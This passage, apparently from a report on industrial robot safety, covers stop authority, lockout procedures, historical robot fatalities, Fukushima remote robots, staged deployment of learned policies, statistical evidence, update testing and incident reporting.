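Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. An Australian coal mine with automated cutting machinery does something similar by rotating miners between the surface control room and underground work, which keeps their knowledge current and breaks up long periods of sitting. Rotation becomes harder as automation removes the underground jobs, and impossible if the control room is in another city.

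No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general methods of diagnosis. Bainbridge found it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Retraining a robot's learned policy makes this worse because it can leave the supervisor's experience out of date. After each update, supervisors need time to watch how the new version works and how it fails.

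One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs with its automated trucks and accepted 80, based on their trust in automation, willingness to retrain and interest in the technology rather than their age. The recruits trained extensively on simulators, where they learned above all to recognise trouble early enough to stop the trucks. Selecting for trust seems risky because overtrust is a known hazard, so a mine might do well to include a few sceptics. Another mine started its dozer operators on two machines each and gradually increased the number to four. Any employer could sensibly test a staffing estimate this way.

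### Authority to stop, and a say in the system

Supervisors must be able to stop a robot without asking a production manager. Otherwise, they could easily be blamed for an accident even though they had no authority to stop production. At the foundry, three out of four alarms are false, so most stops will look unnecessary afterwards. If managers criticise each one, supervisors will learn to wait for more evidence, and the monitor's early alarms will lose their value. Managers should judge a stop by what the supervisor knew at the time.

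People on the ground need the same authority, since they often notice the danger first. In 2018 an automated drill in Western Australia crossed into an area where people were working because someone had set its boundary incorrectly. Workers saw it behind a manned drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away.

A phone or radio call is an unreliable way to stop a machine. At Wilpinjong, the excavator driver couldn't get through on the busy radio channel, and by the time he reached the dozer operator on another, the dozer had stopped by itself. The mine then required everyone entering the area to carry a portable device that stops all dozers within 400 metres, for any reason. It also fitted the excavator with an automatic proximity stop. An earlier risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible control, but the mine had considered it not reasonably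 practicable.

Authority to override a machine's safety protections should be much narrower than authority to stop it. An unnecessary stop interrupts production, but a mistaken override can start a truck while somebody is climbing aboard.

Workers' trust in a machine can also change how they behave around it. In January 2018 a light-vehicle driver continued through an intersection and passed less than 10 metres from an automated truck that had braked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop, but it might not have stopped in time on a wet road.

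The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends that mines consult workers on automation and its hazards. Workers can supply information that a control room lacks. A water-cart driver told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that roads had become rougher since automated trucks arrived, and suggested varying the trucks' wheel paths to avoid ruts. Controllers complained of poorly designed screens, but expected to wait a long time for suppliers to change them. Consultation is most useful before an employer buys the system, when the employer can still make such changes a condition of the contract.

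Some disagreements are about how much risk to accept. After an incident at Goonyella, Mining Monthly quoted a union official who wanted no vehicle, automated or otherwise, to operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. Enforcing this rule strictly would often stop trucks, and mines would object to the cost. But underground mines already practise a similar separation, and the rule would have protected the two operators boarding the trucks in 2019, even though the control room had misunderstood why the trucks had stopped.

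## Stopping a robot, entering its area and restarting it

A stationary robot may be off, paused or waiting for a signal, and a person beside it often can't tell which. More than half of the deaths in the US records happened during maintenance, so the danger often begins after the robot stops. The accident evidence comes from conventional and remotely operated machines, but the same steps apply when a learned policy controls the arm.

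### Three kinds of stop

An operational stop is an ordinary pause in production. The control program halts the arm, usually with its motors still powered, and keeps its place in the cycle. The arm can start moving again as soon as a signal arrives, so this stop doesn't protect anyone inside the fence.

The safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when somebody opens the gate. It may cut the power or hold the arm in a monitored standstill with the power on. OSHA notes that after a standstill the robot may resume without anyone pressing a restart button once the sensors no longer detect a person. This suits a workstation where a person and a robot take turns, but the sensors have to detect everybody, including someone crouching behind a fixture.

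An emergency stop is a button that overrides every other command. Once it is pressed, the machine must stay stopped until someone resets the button and then gives a separate start command. The button only works if somebody notices the danger and knows what to press. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over the fence around a robot instead of opening it. He accidentally activated the robot, which crushed him. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts that his colleagues didn't know how to turn the robot off, although opening the fence would have cut its power.

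A stop button is no substitute for a lockout, because anyone can reset it while a technician is still inside.

### Loads that need a planned exit

On some die-casting lines, a robot carries molten aluminium from the furnace in a ladle. Suppose the ladle is moving at 1 metre per second and the arm stops in 0.3 seconds. While the arm brakes, the surface of the metal tilts:

tan(angle) = deceleration / gravity = 3.3 / 9.8, which gives about 19 degrees

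In a ladle 30 centimetres across, the metal rises about 5 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. If the arm takes two seconds to stop, the metal rises less than 1 centimetre. Even after this slower stop, the metal can't stay in the ladle for long, because it will solidify. The planned procedure is to keep the ladle level, pour the metal back into the furnace or into an empty mould, and only then switch off the robot.

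A load hanging from a cable also keeps moving after the crane stops. If a crane moving at 1 metre per second stops dead, a load on a 5-metre cable swings about 0.7 metres past the stopping point and then back. Cutting the power may make a crane drop a load held by an electromagnet, or make a humanoid robot fall over.

Stopping the robot gently requires more space around it. With a two-second stop, the separation formula for a person walking towards the robot gives about 4.8 metres instead of 1.2. Few foundries have that much space, so it is usually better to fit a gate that stays locked until the ladle is empty. The emergency button still has to work at any moment. EU machinery law requires it to stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, so the integrator must either decide beforehand how hard the arm may brake with a full ladle or fill the ladle less.

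Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, extends this to robots that lose permission to continue although nothing is broken, as when a supervisor withdraws approval halfway through a task. The article recommends approving the ways a robot can exit a task in advance, then withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the plan. Without random timing, engineers might test only at convenient moments, such as between cycles. When a learned policy does the work, a written program should still carry out the exit, since the policy may never have been trained on a demonstration of abandoning a task.

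### From the stop to the restart

Suppose a fragment has stuck in the foundry's mould and the supervisor sends a technician.

1. Choose the stop. If nobody is in danger, the supervisor uses the planned exit, so that the arm puts down its casting first. Pressing the emergency button out of habit can leave a hot casting hanging over the place where the technician has to work.

2. Confirm the safe state. The technician checks the robot's mode on the controller. A remote supervisor also has to check that the video is live, since a frozen picture of a moving arm shows a still one. A clock in the camera's view makes this obvious.

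3. Secure the load and the stored energy. Springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can move a machine after the power is off, and a raised arm can drop if a brake fails. The technician props the arm, closes the air supply and releases the pressure. A gauge above zero or a gripper that is still clamped shut means that energy remains. If the gauge climbs again, the supply is still open, so this step overlaps with the next.

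4. Lock out. Everyone who will enter puts a personal lock on the power switch and the air valve, and keeps the key. Somebody then presses the start button to check that nothing moves, and returns the control to off. A common mistake is to lock off the robot but not the casting machine or the conveyor. The test should reveal this if it covers every machine in the cell. Fewer locks than people means that somebody has no protection.

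5. Enter through the gate. In 1984 an operator of an American die-casting machine crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, bypassing the gate that would have stopped the robot. The back end of the robot crushed him, and Posch suggests that he had thought that side was safe. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Some faults can only be found with the power on. OSHA then wants the robot in manual mode, moving at no more than 250 millimetres per second, while the technician holds an enabling switch halfway in. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, as a frightened person might.

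6. Clear the fault. Pulling out the fragment can release whatever it was holding back, so the technician stands to one side. The technician should also look for the cause. If the fault log lists the same dirty sensor five times in a shift, wiping it a sixth time will only lead to another entry.

7. Leave. The technician takes out the tools and replaces the guards, and each person removes their own lock. A lock left on the switch may mean that its owner is still inside. The dangerous response is to cut it off because production is waiting.

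8. Check that nobody remains. Somebody walks through the cell and looks behind and under the machines, then compares the people outside with the names of those who went in. Counting locks isn't enough, because a person who entered without one leaves no trace on the switch. Colleagues had not noticed the contractor whom the restarted palletising robot killed in South Korea.

9. Restart from outside. The person at the controls needs a view of the whole cell, and a warning should sound early enough for anyone inside to get out or press a stop button. Resetting the safety system or turning on the power must not itself start the robot. In one accident that OSHA describes, a worker accidentally tripped a power switch and the robot struck the hand of a colleague who was servicing it. Only one control position should be able to start the robot, or a supervisor in a distant control room could restart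 it while the technician is still inside.

After a restart, a conventional program can return to a known step, but a learned policy may have to start from a scene that was not in its demonstrations, such as one with a forgotten spanner in view or the arm in an odd position. A conventional program should therefore move the arm to its normal starting position before the policy takes over, and the first cycle should run slowly.

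### The death of Regina Elsea

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, had operated machines at Ajin USA's car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, for about three months. Robots there welded dashboard parts in a line of enclosed cells. Welding dust settled on the sensors that detected the parts, and operators regularly entered the cells to wipe the sensors by hand.

Ajin's written lockout procedure required operators to put the robots on hold, switch to manual mode, open the back gate and hang their own locks on it. An electrical interlock kept the robots off while the gate was open, and the locks prevented anyone from closing it. The procedure relied on the interlock working, so it was weaker than locking off the power. It would still have saved Elsea, whose supervisor later conceded that a single lock on the gate would have kept the arm from moving.

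On 18 June 2016 a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the cells. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order* reconstructs what happened next, largely from security camera footage. A manager and several employees went in through the front gate without locking out, and the supervisor followed. Elsea entered more than a minute after the first of them. Within about ten seconds, a robot started, and its arm struck her and pinned her against another machine. She was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor. Her colleagues freed her, but she died in hospital the next morning.

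The judge made no finding on what restarted the robot. Clearing the sensor might have done it, but employees were also at the control panel outside. The people in the cell may have taken a minute without movement as good evidence that the robots were off. The supervisor testified that he had assumed somebody had locked the machine out.

Workers routinely skipped the lockout. One operator testified that changing a welding tip took three or four minutes with a lockout and one or two without. Another changed tips four or five times a day, so at that rate locking out would have added about ten minutes to an operator's day. Managers had received warnings by email in October 2014, November 2015 and May 2016. An OSHA inspector who walked through the plant in March 2016 saw nobody skip the lockout, but word of the visit had spread and employees were on their best behaviour. Security camera footage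 showed workers entering cells without locking out at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did nothing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Any employer with cameras over its cells could check for skipped lockouts by reviewing footage of an ordinary hour.

OSHA cited Ajin for 51 violations, 48 of them willful, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M*. In a willful violation, the employer intentionally disregards a safety rule or is plainly indifferent to it. The trade magazine ISHN gave a lower figure of 23 when OSHA announced the citations. The figures differ because OSHA grouped three breaches of the lockout rule under one item each time somebody entered without a lock.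 OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million.

In February 2023 an administrative law judge upheld most of the violations, with penalties of just over $1.3 million. The judge let OSHA charge each worker's entry separately, since one person's compliance doesn't ensure anyone else's. He threw out the charges about two workers because the evidence was unreliable. He also rejected the charge that Ajin had failed to provide locks. One operator described sharing a lock during shortages, but Ajin's records showed that some of the workers concerned had received locks. He reduced five charges about unguarded welding presses from willful to serious.

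Ajin had already pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2020. The court imposed the maximum fine of $500,000, ordered $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate and put the company on probation for three years, with an outside auditor and weekly lockout inspections. David Michaels, who headed OSHA when it issued the citations, also blamed Hyundai and Kia, whose production targets often kept suppliers' employees at work six or seven days a week.

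Stricter enforcement was necessary, but Ajin could also have reduced the need to enter cells. Operators could reach some sensors from the front of a cell, where a light curtain protected them, but not the one Elsea was trying to clear. Moving that sensor, or fitting an air jet to blow off the dust, might have removed the reason for going in.

### Robert Williams in the storage racks

Robert Williams, the first person known to have been killed by a robot, also died while making up for a machine's fault. He worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where an automated system stored castings on racks five storeys high. On 25 January 1979 the system was giving wrong inventory readings, so Ford had Williams climb up and fetch parts by hand. One of the system's one-ton transfer vehicles, which was still running, struck him from behind on the third level and killed him instantly. Nobody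 found his body for half an hour.

At Ajin the machine had stopped and people wanted it running again. At Ford the robots were still moving when a man went in to do the part of their job that had failed, and he was killed without anyone restarting a machine. Employers should therefore require the same lockout for doing a robot's job by hand as for repairing it, and keep someone in contact with the person inside. A warehouse manager who sends a worker into a robot aisle for one missing box while the robots are running takes the same risk as Ford did.

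### Places where nobody can go in

Locking out the robots would not make it safe for people to enter the wrecked reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, because the radiation is too high. In April 2026 an instrument about five metres above the bottom of the Unit 2 reactor measured around 4.7 sieverts per hour, China Daily (2026) reports. A person there would receive 50 millisieverts, the most Japan allows a radiation worker in any one year, in less than 40 seconds. An hour's exposure would kill roughly half of those exposed if they were not treated. Radiation on the building's fifth floor reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts per hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026), so operators remove fuel from the storage pool with a remotely controlled crane.

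People have steered most of the Fukushima robots by remote control, so the loss of robots there provides evidence about cables, cameras and planning, but very little about AI.

In October 2011 a tracked robot called Quince became stranded in the Unit 2 building at Fukushima Daiichi when its communication cable failed. In April 2015 a robot got stuck inside Unit 1's containment vessel, the steel shell around the reactor, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, cut its cable. A second robot went in days later and travelled round the other way, but its camera deteriorated and TEPCO abandoned it too. In February 2017 operators pulled a cleaning robot out of Unit 2 when radiation began to darken its camera picture. A week later, debris jammed a track on the next robot, and TEPCO left it inside.

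Retrieving a robot starts with its line. A cable carries power and pictures through walls that block radio, and a strong one can drag out a dead robot, but it can also snag. Friction at each corner multiplies the pull needed:

pull = drag × e^(μθ)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between the cable and the corners, and θ is the total angle the cable turns through, in radians. Suppose a dead robot takes 200 newtons to drag and its cable passes three right-angled corners with a coefficient of friction of 0.3. The operators have to pull with about 820 newtons, roughly four times as hard. They should test this pull in a mock-up with the robot switched off, because a cable strong enough for a straight corridor may snap on the real route.

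A spare robot lets the work continue if the first fails, but a spare with the same camera may fail in the same way, so it should differ in whichever part is most likely to fail. Sending robots in one at a time also limits the loss. In March 2026, operators flew tiny remote-controlled drones through a containment vessel one at a time, according to Newsday.

Before a robot goes in, the plan should include rules for turning back and for abandoning the robot. If its camera can survive 100 sieverts and the radiation is 10 sieverts per hour, the camera will last ten hours. With two hours to drive out and two in reserve, the robot has to turn back after six. The 2017 cleaning robot came out because its operators acted while it could still move. The plan should also specify who may order the cable cut and where a failing robot may stop without blocking the next one.

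People still have to work at the entrance. The first attempt to retrieve melted fuel from Unit 2 stopped in August 2024 because workers had put the pipes that push the device inwards in the wrong order. Cameras then failed in September, and TEPCO replaced them. The device brought out about 0.7 grams in November. The Independent reported that the same device, called Telesco, went back in April 2025 for a sample from closer to the core. It retrieved about 0.2 grams.

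TEPCO could repair the device because it could bring it back, but every repair exposes somebody to radiation. An employer should set a limit on the total dose for rescue work in advance, and someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should enforce it. Otherwise the employer might send people to recover a stuck robot worth millions from the place where it was meant to replace them. Mines and chemical plants need similar limits for unstable tunnels and toxic tanks. If the plan has no safe way to send a person in, the employer has to accept losing the robot.

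The newest machine at Unit 2 is much harder to abandon. It is an arm 22 metres long that weighs 4.6 tons and has 18 axes, according to IRID (2026), the research institute that developed it. The arm enters through an opening in the containment vessel. TEPCO (2026) planned to house it in a metal box at this opening, behind a structure that isolates the inside of the vessel from the outside. If the arm jammed halfway, it could block the opening and might prevent TEPCO from closing it. In February, TEPCO (2026) reported that the arm's trial runs before delivery had included surveying the area below the reactor and cutting away obstacles.

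The arm entered the Fukushima reactor on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Over about half a year, it is due to cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and map the interior. TEPCO expects to start using it to remove debris in 2027, probably several grams. The two earlier retrievals removed about 0.9 grams in total. The three damaged reactors hold 880 tons of debris, according to Ida (2026), in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*.

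AI may take over some of the control. 김 (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that Japan's government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium this year on robots that AI controls autonomously. Candidates include drones and pipe-cutting arms, which could prepare for large-scale debris removal at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037. A robot that can find its own way out would be valuable when a cable breaks, as Quince's did. But few training images show the inside of a melted reactor, and an operator who has lost the video link can't correct a wrong turn. Developers should test the return journey with the link cut and the camera failing before they send such a robot in without a tether.

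## Controlling updates and keeping evidence

After a stopped robot restarts, the employer must still decide over the following months whether to keep it in service and how closely someone must supervise it. Engineers can't check a learned policy by reading it, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that deep neural networks are also hard to verify with the mathematical proofs used for ordinary critical software. The decision therefore depends mostly on tests and on records of the robot at work.

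### Introducing a robot in stages

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. A vision-language-action (VLA) model had to pick transparent bags of accessories from a bin and tuck them into cardboard packages. The team rehearsed in a mock-up, then spent about two weeks on the factory floor. At first the bin held only a few bags, placed where the arm could grasp them safely and with their contents settled at one end. The team removed these simplifications over three rounds, and the model had to succeed in at least 70% of attempts before each new round.

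The final success rate still fell short of the team's expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, where they could stop the package from closing flat. A 70% threshold is reasonable for deciding when to try harder scenes, but at the foundry it would mean 300 failures a shift.

The employer should write down the conditions for moving forward and back before each stage begins, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The table shows how the foundry might do this, with example figures.

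| Stage | Supervision | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with nobody near | A supervisor watches every cycle from outside a locked fence | 3,000 cycles in a row without damage to the mould, and the arm stops in every gate test | Any failed gate test ends the trials until engineers find the cause |
| Supervised production | One supervisor for this arm | 40 shifts with at most 2% failed cycles, and the monitor catches at least 80% of failures | More than 250 failures in ten shifts, or any movement outside the operating limits |
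| Wider use | One supervisor for two arms, then more arms | Each added arm first completes its own supervised production | An unexplained near miss, alarms that wait too long, or a new model version |

Any supervisor should be able to order an immediate return to the previous software version, but installing an update should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for production targets.

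### What a clean record can prove

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* = 2.996 / *n*, or about 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n* per hour, the chance of *n* hours without a failure would be less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications. The rule also applies to cycles, so 3,000 cycles without damage to the mould show with 95% confidence that the arm damages it less than once in 1,000 cycles.

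| Record without a dangerous failure | Hours | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot for 6,000 hours | 6,000 | 1 per 2,000 hours |
| 10 robots for 6,000 hours each | 60,000 | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| 500 robots for 6,000 hours each | 3,000,000 | 1 per million hours |

A single robot that runs for 6,000 hours in a year without a dangerous failure could still average three such failures a year. The last row shows that demonstrating performance level d takes three million hours without a dangerous failure. If one occurs in that time, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and demonstrating the same level takes 4.7 million hours.

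Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses this formula to calculate that a car would need to drive about 844 million miles without failure to show it is twice as safe as a human driver. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that people commonly call such distances unaffordable. One practical answer is "confidence bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* as limiting exposure early on and extending it as safe operation accumulates.

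A simple calculation shows why the early steps should be short. If engineers start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* failure-free hours, the chance that the next *m* hours will also be failure-free is *n*/(*n* + *m*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, that chance is 91% for the next 100 hours but only 50% for the next 1,000. The estimate is pessimistic because engineers usually know something about the machine, but it is a good reason to review a new robot often at first.

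Operating hours count as evidence that a safety function works only if the function is used during them. An arm that runs all night with its gate shut provides no evidence that opening the gate will stop the arm. If technicians open the gate ten times a day, it takes 300 days to collect 3,000 openings, although deliberate tests can speed this up.

The hours from 500 identical robots are also not fully independent, because the robots share one policy and its weaknesses. If steam on the lens makes the policy fail and none of the sites has steam, three million hours do not test that weakness. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, found a similar problem in simulation. They planted three bad updates in each of four training runs to test whether software would detect the drop in performance. It detected nine of the 12, but all three misses were in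 one run, so the researchers treat the result as four observations rather than 12. Employers can reduce this problem by collecting hours at sites with different lighting, products and shifts.

### What an update does to the evidence

*Certified Control* (2021) argues that changing a driverless car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven before the change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough to carry evidence over from one version to the next.

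Discarding all the evidence from the old version is wasteful if the new one is very similar. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much earlier evidence still counts. In its example, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in winter count as about 120 in summer. The car's software stays the same, and the calculation assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so an employer can't apply the same ratio to a retrained policy.

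For now, the safest approach is to restart the count for the policy after each update and keep the evidence for parts the update doesn't affect, such as the gate switch. Frequent updates leave little evidence for each version of the policy. If 500 robots each run 6,000 hours a year and receive a new model every month, each version accumulates only 250,000 hours. Even with no failures, that shows only that the failure rate is below one per 83,000 hours.

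An update can also make the execution monitor less accurate. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 runs of four VLAs that had been recorded on real arms. Without retraining, a monitor's ROC-AUC fell from 62% on its original task to 54% on a new one, little better than chance. Each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new policy from that of the new task.

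The researchers' alternative monitor adjusts its last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. It reached 66% after the switch, which is better but still weak. It needs a reliable record of how each run ended, which the foundry could get partly from its scale. Because the monitor changes after every run, the foundry would have to save its state with every alarm.

### Approving, releasing and withdrawing a version

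Each version needs a record detailed enough to rebuild it exactly. The record should include the model file, training data, camera positions, gripper, instruction wording, monitor and alarm threshold, as well as who approved the version and the test results they based the approval on. Keeping the demonstrations is also useful. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, developed a method that traces a policy's failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most. If the arm keeps pulling at stuck fragments, this method could help engineers find the demonstrations it learned that behavior from.

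Before release, engineers run regression tests, which repeat old tasks and past failures to check that the update hasn't made anything worse. An average can hide such losses. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 970. The new version may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 20 others. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), on language models, calls these new failures negative flips:

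negative flip rate = tests the old version passed and the new one fails / tests the old version passed = 20 / 950 = 2.1%

If all 20 involve broken castings, the foundry should reject the update despite its better average. But one new failure may be bad luck. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on testing world models, treats it as a reason to inspect the case rather than proof of a fault. Repeating each test helps, though even 30 successes in a row only show that the policy fails in less than about 10% of attempts.

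Engineers can fairly test a monitor by replaying recorded images, because a monitor only observes. To test a policy, they have to rebuild the old scenes physically or in a simulator, because once the policy moves the robot differently than in the recording, the later images no longer show what the camera would have captured.

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system compared each retrained VLA with the old one, including on skills that earlier updates had added. It rejected 5 of 12 candidates in simulation. With this system, average success on ten simulated tasks was 74%, compared with 65% without retraining and 66% when the researchers retrained on a fixed schedule and deployed every version. On a real robot, an unchecked update succeeded in 4 of 20 tests, compared with 8 of 20 for the old policy. With so few tests,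 chance could explain the difference.

Checking updates doesn't remove all the risk. On the three simulated tasks that the original policy could do alone, the system with checked updates succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 89% for the system that never retrained. An employer should therefore be slow to update a robot that already works well.

Qin and colleagues tested a strict check that compared the old and new versions over 30 simulated runs each. It blocked all 12 planted bad updates, though these were so bad that it could hardly have missed them. It also refused 22.5% of the updates with no planted fault, although some of those may really have been worse. The foundry should probably accept these refusals, since a refused update means another round of training and a bad one can wreck a mould.

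A version that passes should go first to a few robots, at sites that differ as much as possible. If ten of 500 arms run it for 200 hours each, a fault that occurs on average once per 1,000 hours has an 86% chance of appearing, while one that occurs once per million hours has a 0.2% chance. A limited release is therefore likely to find common faults, but protection against rare dangerous ones still has to come from the separate safety system.

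The employer can return to the old version quickly only if it has kept that version with its matching monitor and settings, and has practised the switch. The switch should happen between cycles, with the gripper empty. If someone has moved a camera since the update, the old version may no longer work well, so it needs a short test before production resumes.

### What to record

| Event | What to log |
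|---|---|
| Every event | Time, robot, software versions, operating mode, and synchronised images and commands from before and after |
| Intervention | Who intervened, why, what they did and how long it took |
| Near miss | Who was nearby, how close they came to harm and what prevented it |
| Alarm | Score, threshold, response time, and whether the failure was real |
| Missed failure | Who found it, where, and how many cycles later |

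The employer has to define "intervention", or supervisors will count different things. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tests a VLA in continuous runs, counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts the run. The foundry should also count small acts of help, such as nudging a casting into place, because otherwise the robot will seem to need less supervision than it does.

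Logs need to count false alarms and missed failures separately. Salako and Muhammad describe a driverless-car monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only "four errors", an assessor can't tell whether the car braked four times unnecessarily or failed to brake four times when it was in danger. They show that even a deliberately cautious assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data.

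It is also hard to judge whether an intervention was necessary. If a supervisor stops the arm and nothing bad happens, the stop may have prevented an accident or interrupted a good cycle. Somebody has to use the images and commands recorded before the stop to work out what would have happened without it. The retention periods in EU law cover only some of this data, so employers need their own rule for keeping the rest. A court may also ask for that data after an injury.

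### Detecting slow decline

A worn gripper pad or a dusty lens may reduce performance a little each week. The foundry can track retries, interventions and failures per 1,000 cycles, as well as cycle time, entries into the cell, and defects that workers find further down the line. It should also track the arm's stopping time in gate tests, because worn brakes increase the distance people need to keep from it.

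One shift is too short to reveal a small change. At a 2% failure rate, the arm fails an average of 20 times in a 1,000-cycle shift, but chance alone often produces anything from 11 to 29 failures. If the rate rises to 2.5%, the average rises to 25, which is still within that range. Over ten shifts, the average total rises from 200 to 250, while chance would rarely take it above about 230 at the old rate. Real failures tend to cluster, so the normal ranges are somewhat wider than these figures.

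Monitoring should compare a version's current performance with its performance when it was approved, not with its performance in recent weeks. The detector that Qin and colleagues tested responds when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three measurements. If performance fell by 3% a month, it would be down by almost a third after a year, but the detector would never respond because performance would never be more than 6% below that median.

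Safety figures also need a production figure beside them. Qin and colleagues built software to block unsafe movements, and on five of six simulated tasks it removed at least 98% of violations. But it cancelled at least three-quarters of the robot's movements to do so, and the robot completed no tasks. Their original score counted only violations, so the result looked almost perfect.

### When few reports are a bad sign

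A month without near-miss reports may mean that no near misses occurred or that nobody reported them. Suresh and colleagues note that workers may not file injury claims because they fear retaliation, would lose work time or don't understand the system. Near misses are even easier to leave unreported because nobody needs treatment.

The foundry can estimate the gap by comparing camera footage with workers' reports. Suppose a review of the footage finds 20 near misses, and workers reported 12, including six of those on camera. The workers then reported 30% of the near misses on camera. If they also reported 30% of the others, there were about 40 near misses in total, of which 14 appear in neither source. The estimate assumes that workers are no more likely to report an event on camera than any other.

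Managers should expect reports to increase when they make reporting easier, and shouldn't treat the increase as a sign that safety has declined. Bonuses for accident-free months and approval conditions that require few near-miss reports discourage people from reporting.

### Reporting schemes and what they leave out

Official US injury data don't reliably identify robots, let alone AI-driven ones. The data also lack details of how the injuries happened, as Schoonover and colleagues point out. Suresh and colleagues found the Ohio claims by searching for keywords in descriptions of one to three sentences. Three reviewers then read all 2,399 matches and confirmed only 1,076. In 55% of those, they couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage.

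The Ohio study classified 34 claims, or 3%, as involving autonomous or automatic robots. That count doesn't measure injuries from AI, because the category includes conventional guided vehicles. The claims also exclude most very large employers, which insure themselves and often use robots heavily. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* uses federal reports that omit bruises and near misses.

Public AI incident collections have the opposite weakness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on public reports. Its *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) describes robots that crashed into barriers or broke at the waist. Its *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a collision that injured an elderly person, and its *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer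 During AI Motion Test* (2025) covers an incident that spread widely online. AI writes the monitor's summaries and its explanations of why each case counts as an incident. Such a collection is useful for finding examples, but it favours public spectacles over factory injuries such as crushed fingers, and nobody can calculate an injury rate from it.

Some governments may start with AI security incidents rather than injuries, as *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) advises. That would exclude cases where a robot arm injures a technician while doing its normal work. The EU's planned rules on reporting serious incidents with AI in machinery will usually not cover a learned policy that has no safety function. Western Australia's mining rules are a better model in one respect, because mines must report certain dangerous movements even when nobody is hurt.

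*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It discusses near misses, thresholds for mandatory reports, voluntary channels, anonymity and how to learn from reports. For robots, adding a few questions to existing injury forms would be an easy start. Suresh and colleagues suggest asking for the robot's model number. The form should also ask for the software version, whether a learned policy was controlling the movement, and whether the injured person was doing maintenance.

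Today, many employers couldn't answer the questions about software, particularly if the manufacturer updates the robot remotely. Their purchase contracts should require the manufacturer to announce every update in advance and to supply the full version record after an accident.

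## Who is held responsible after an injury

Besides the casting arm, the foundry has a mobile robot that carries crates of castings from the press to the storeroom. A learned policy steers it, and a separate laser scanner stops it when something is close in front of it. One Monday the manufacturer installs an update remotely. The robot used to wait whenever a pallet blocked the aisle, but now it drives around the pallet. The release note mentions only better handling of obstacles.

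A week later a pallet blocks the aisle, and the robot drives around it through a repair bay beside the press. A maintenance worker has locked out the press and is kneeling in the bay to replace a hose, with one leg stretched out on the floor. The scanner's beam passes above the leg, and the robot crushes it. The execution monitor raised an alarm 14 seconds earlier, when the robot left its usual route. The supervisor is dealing with an alarm from the casting arm and opens the new one 35 seconds after it was raised.

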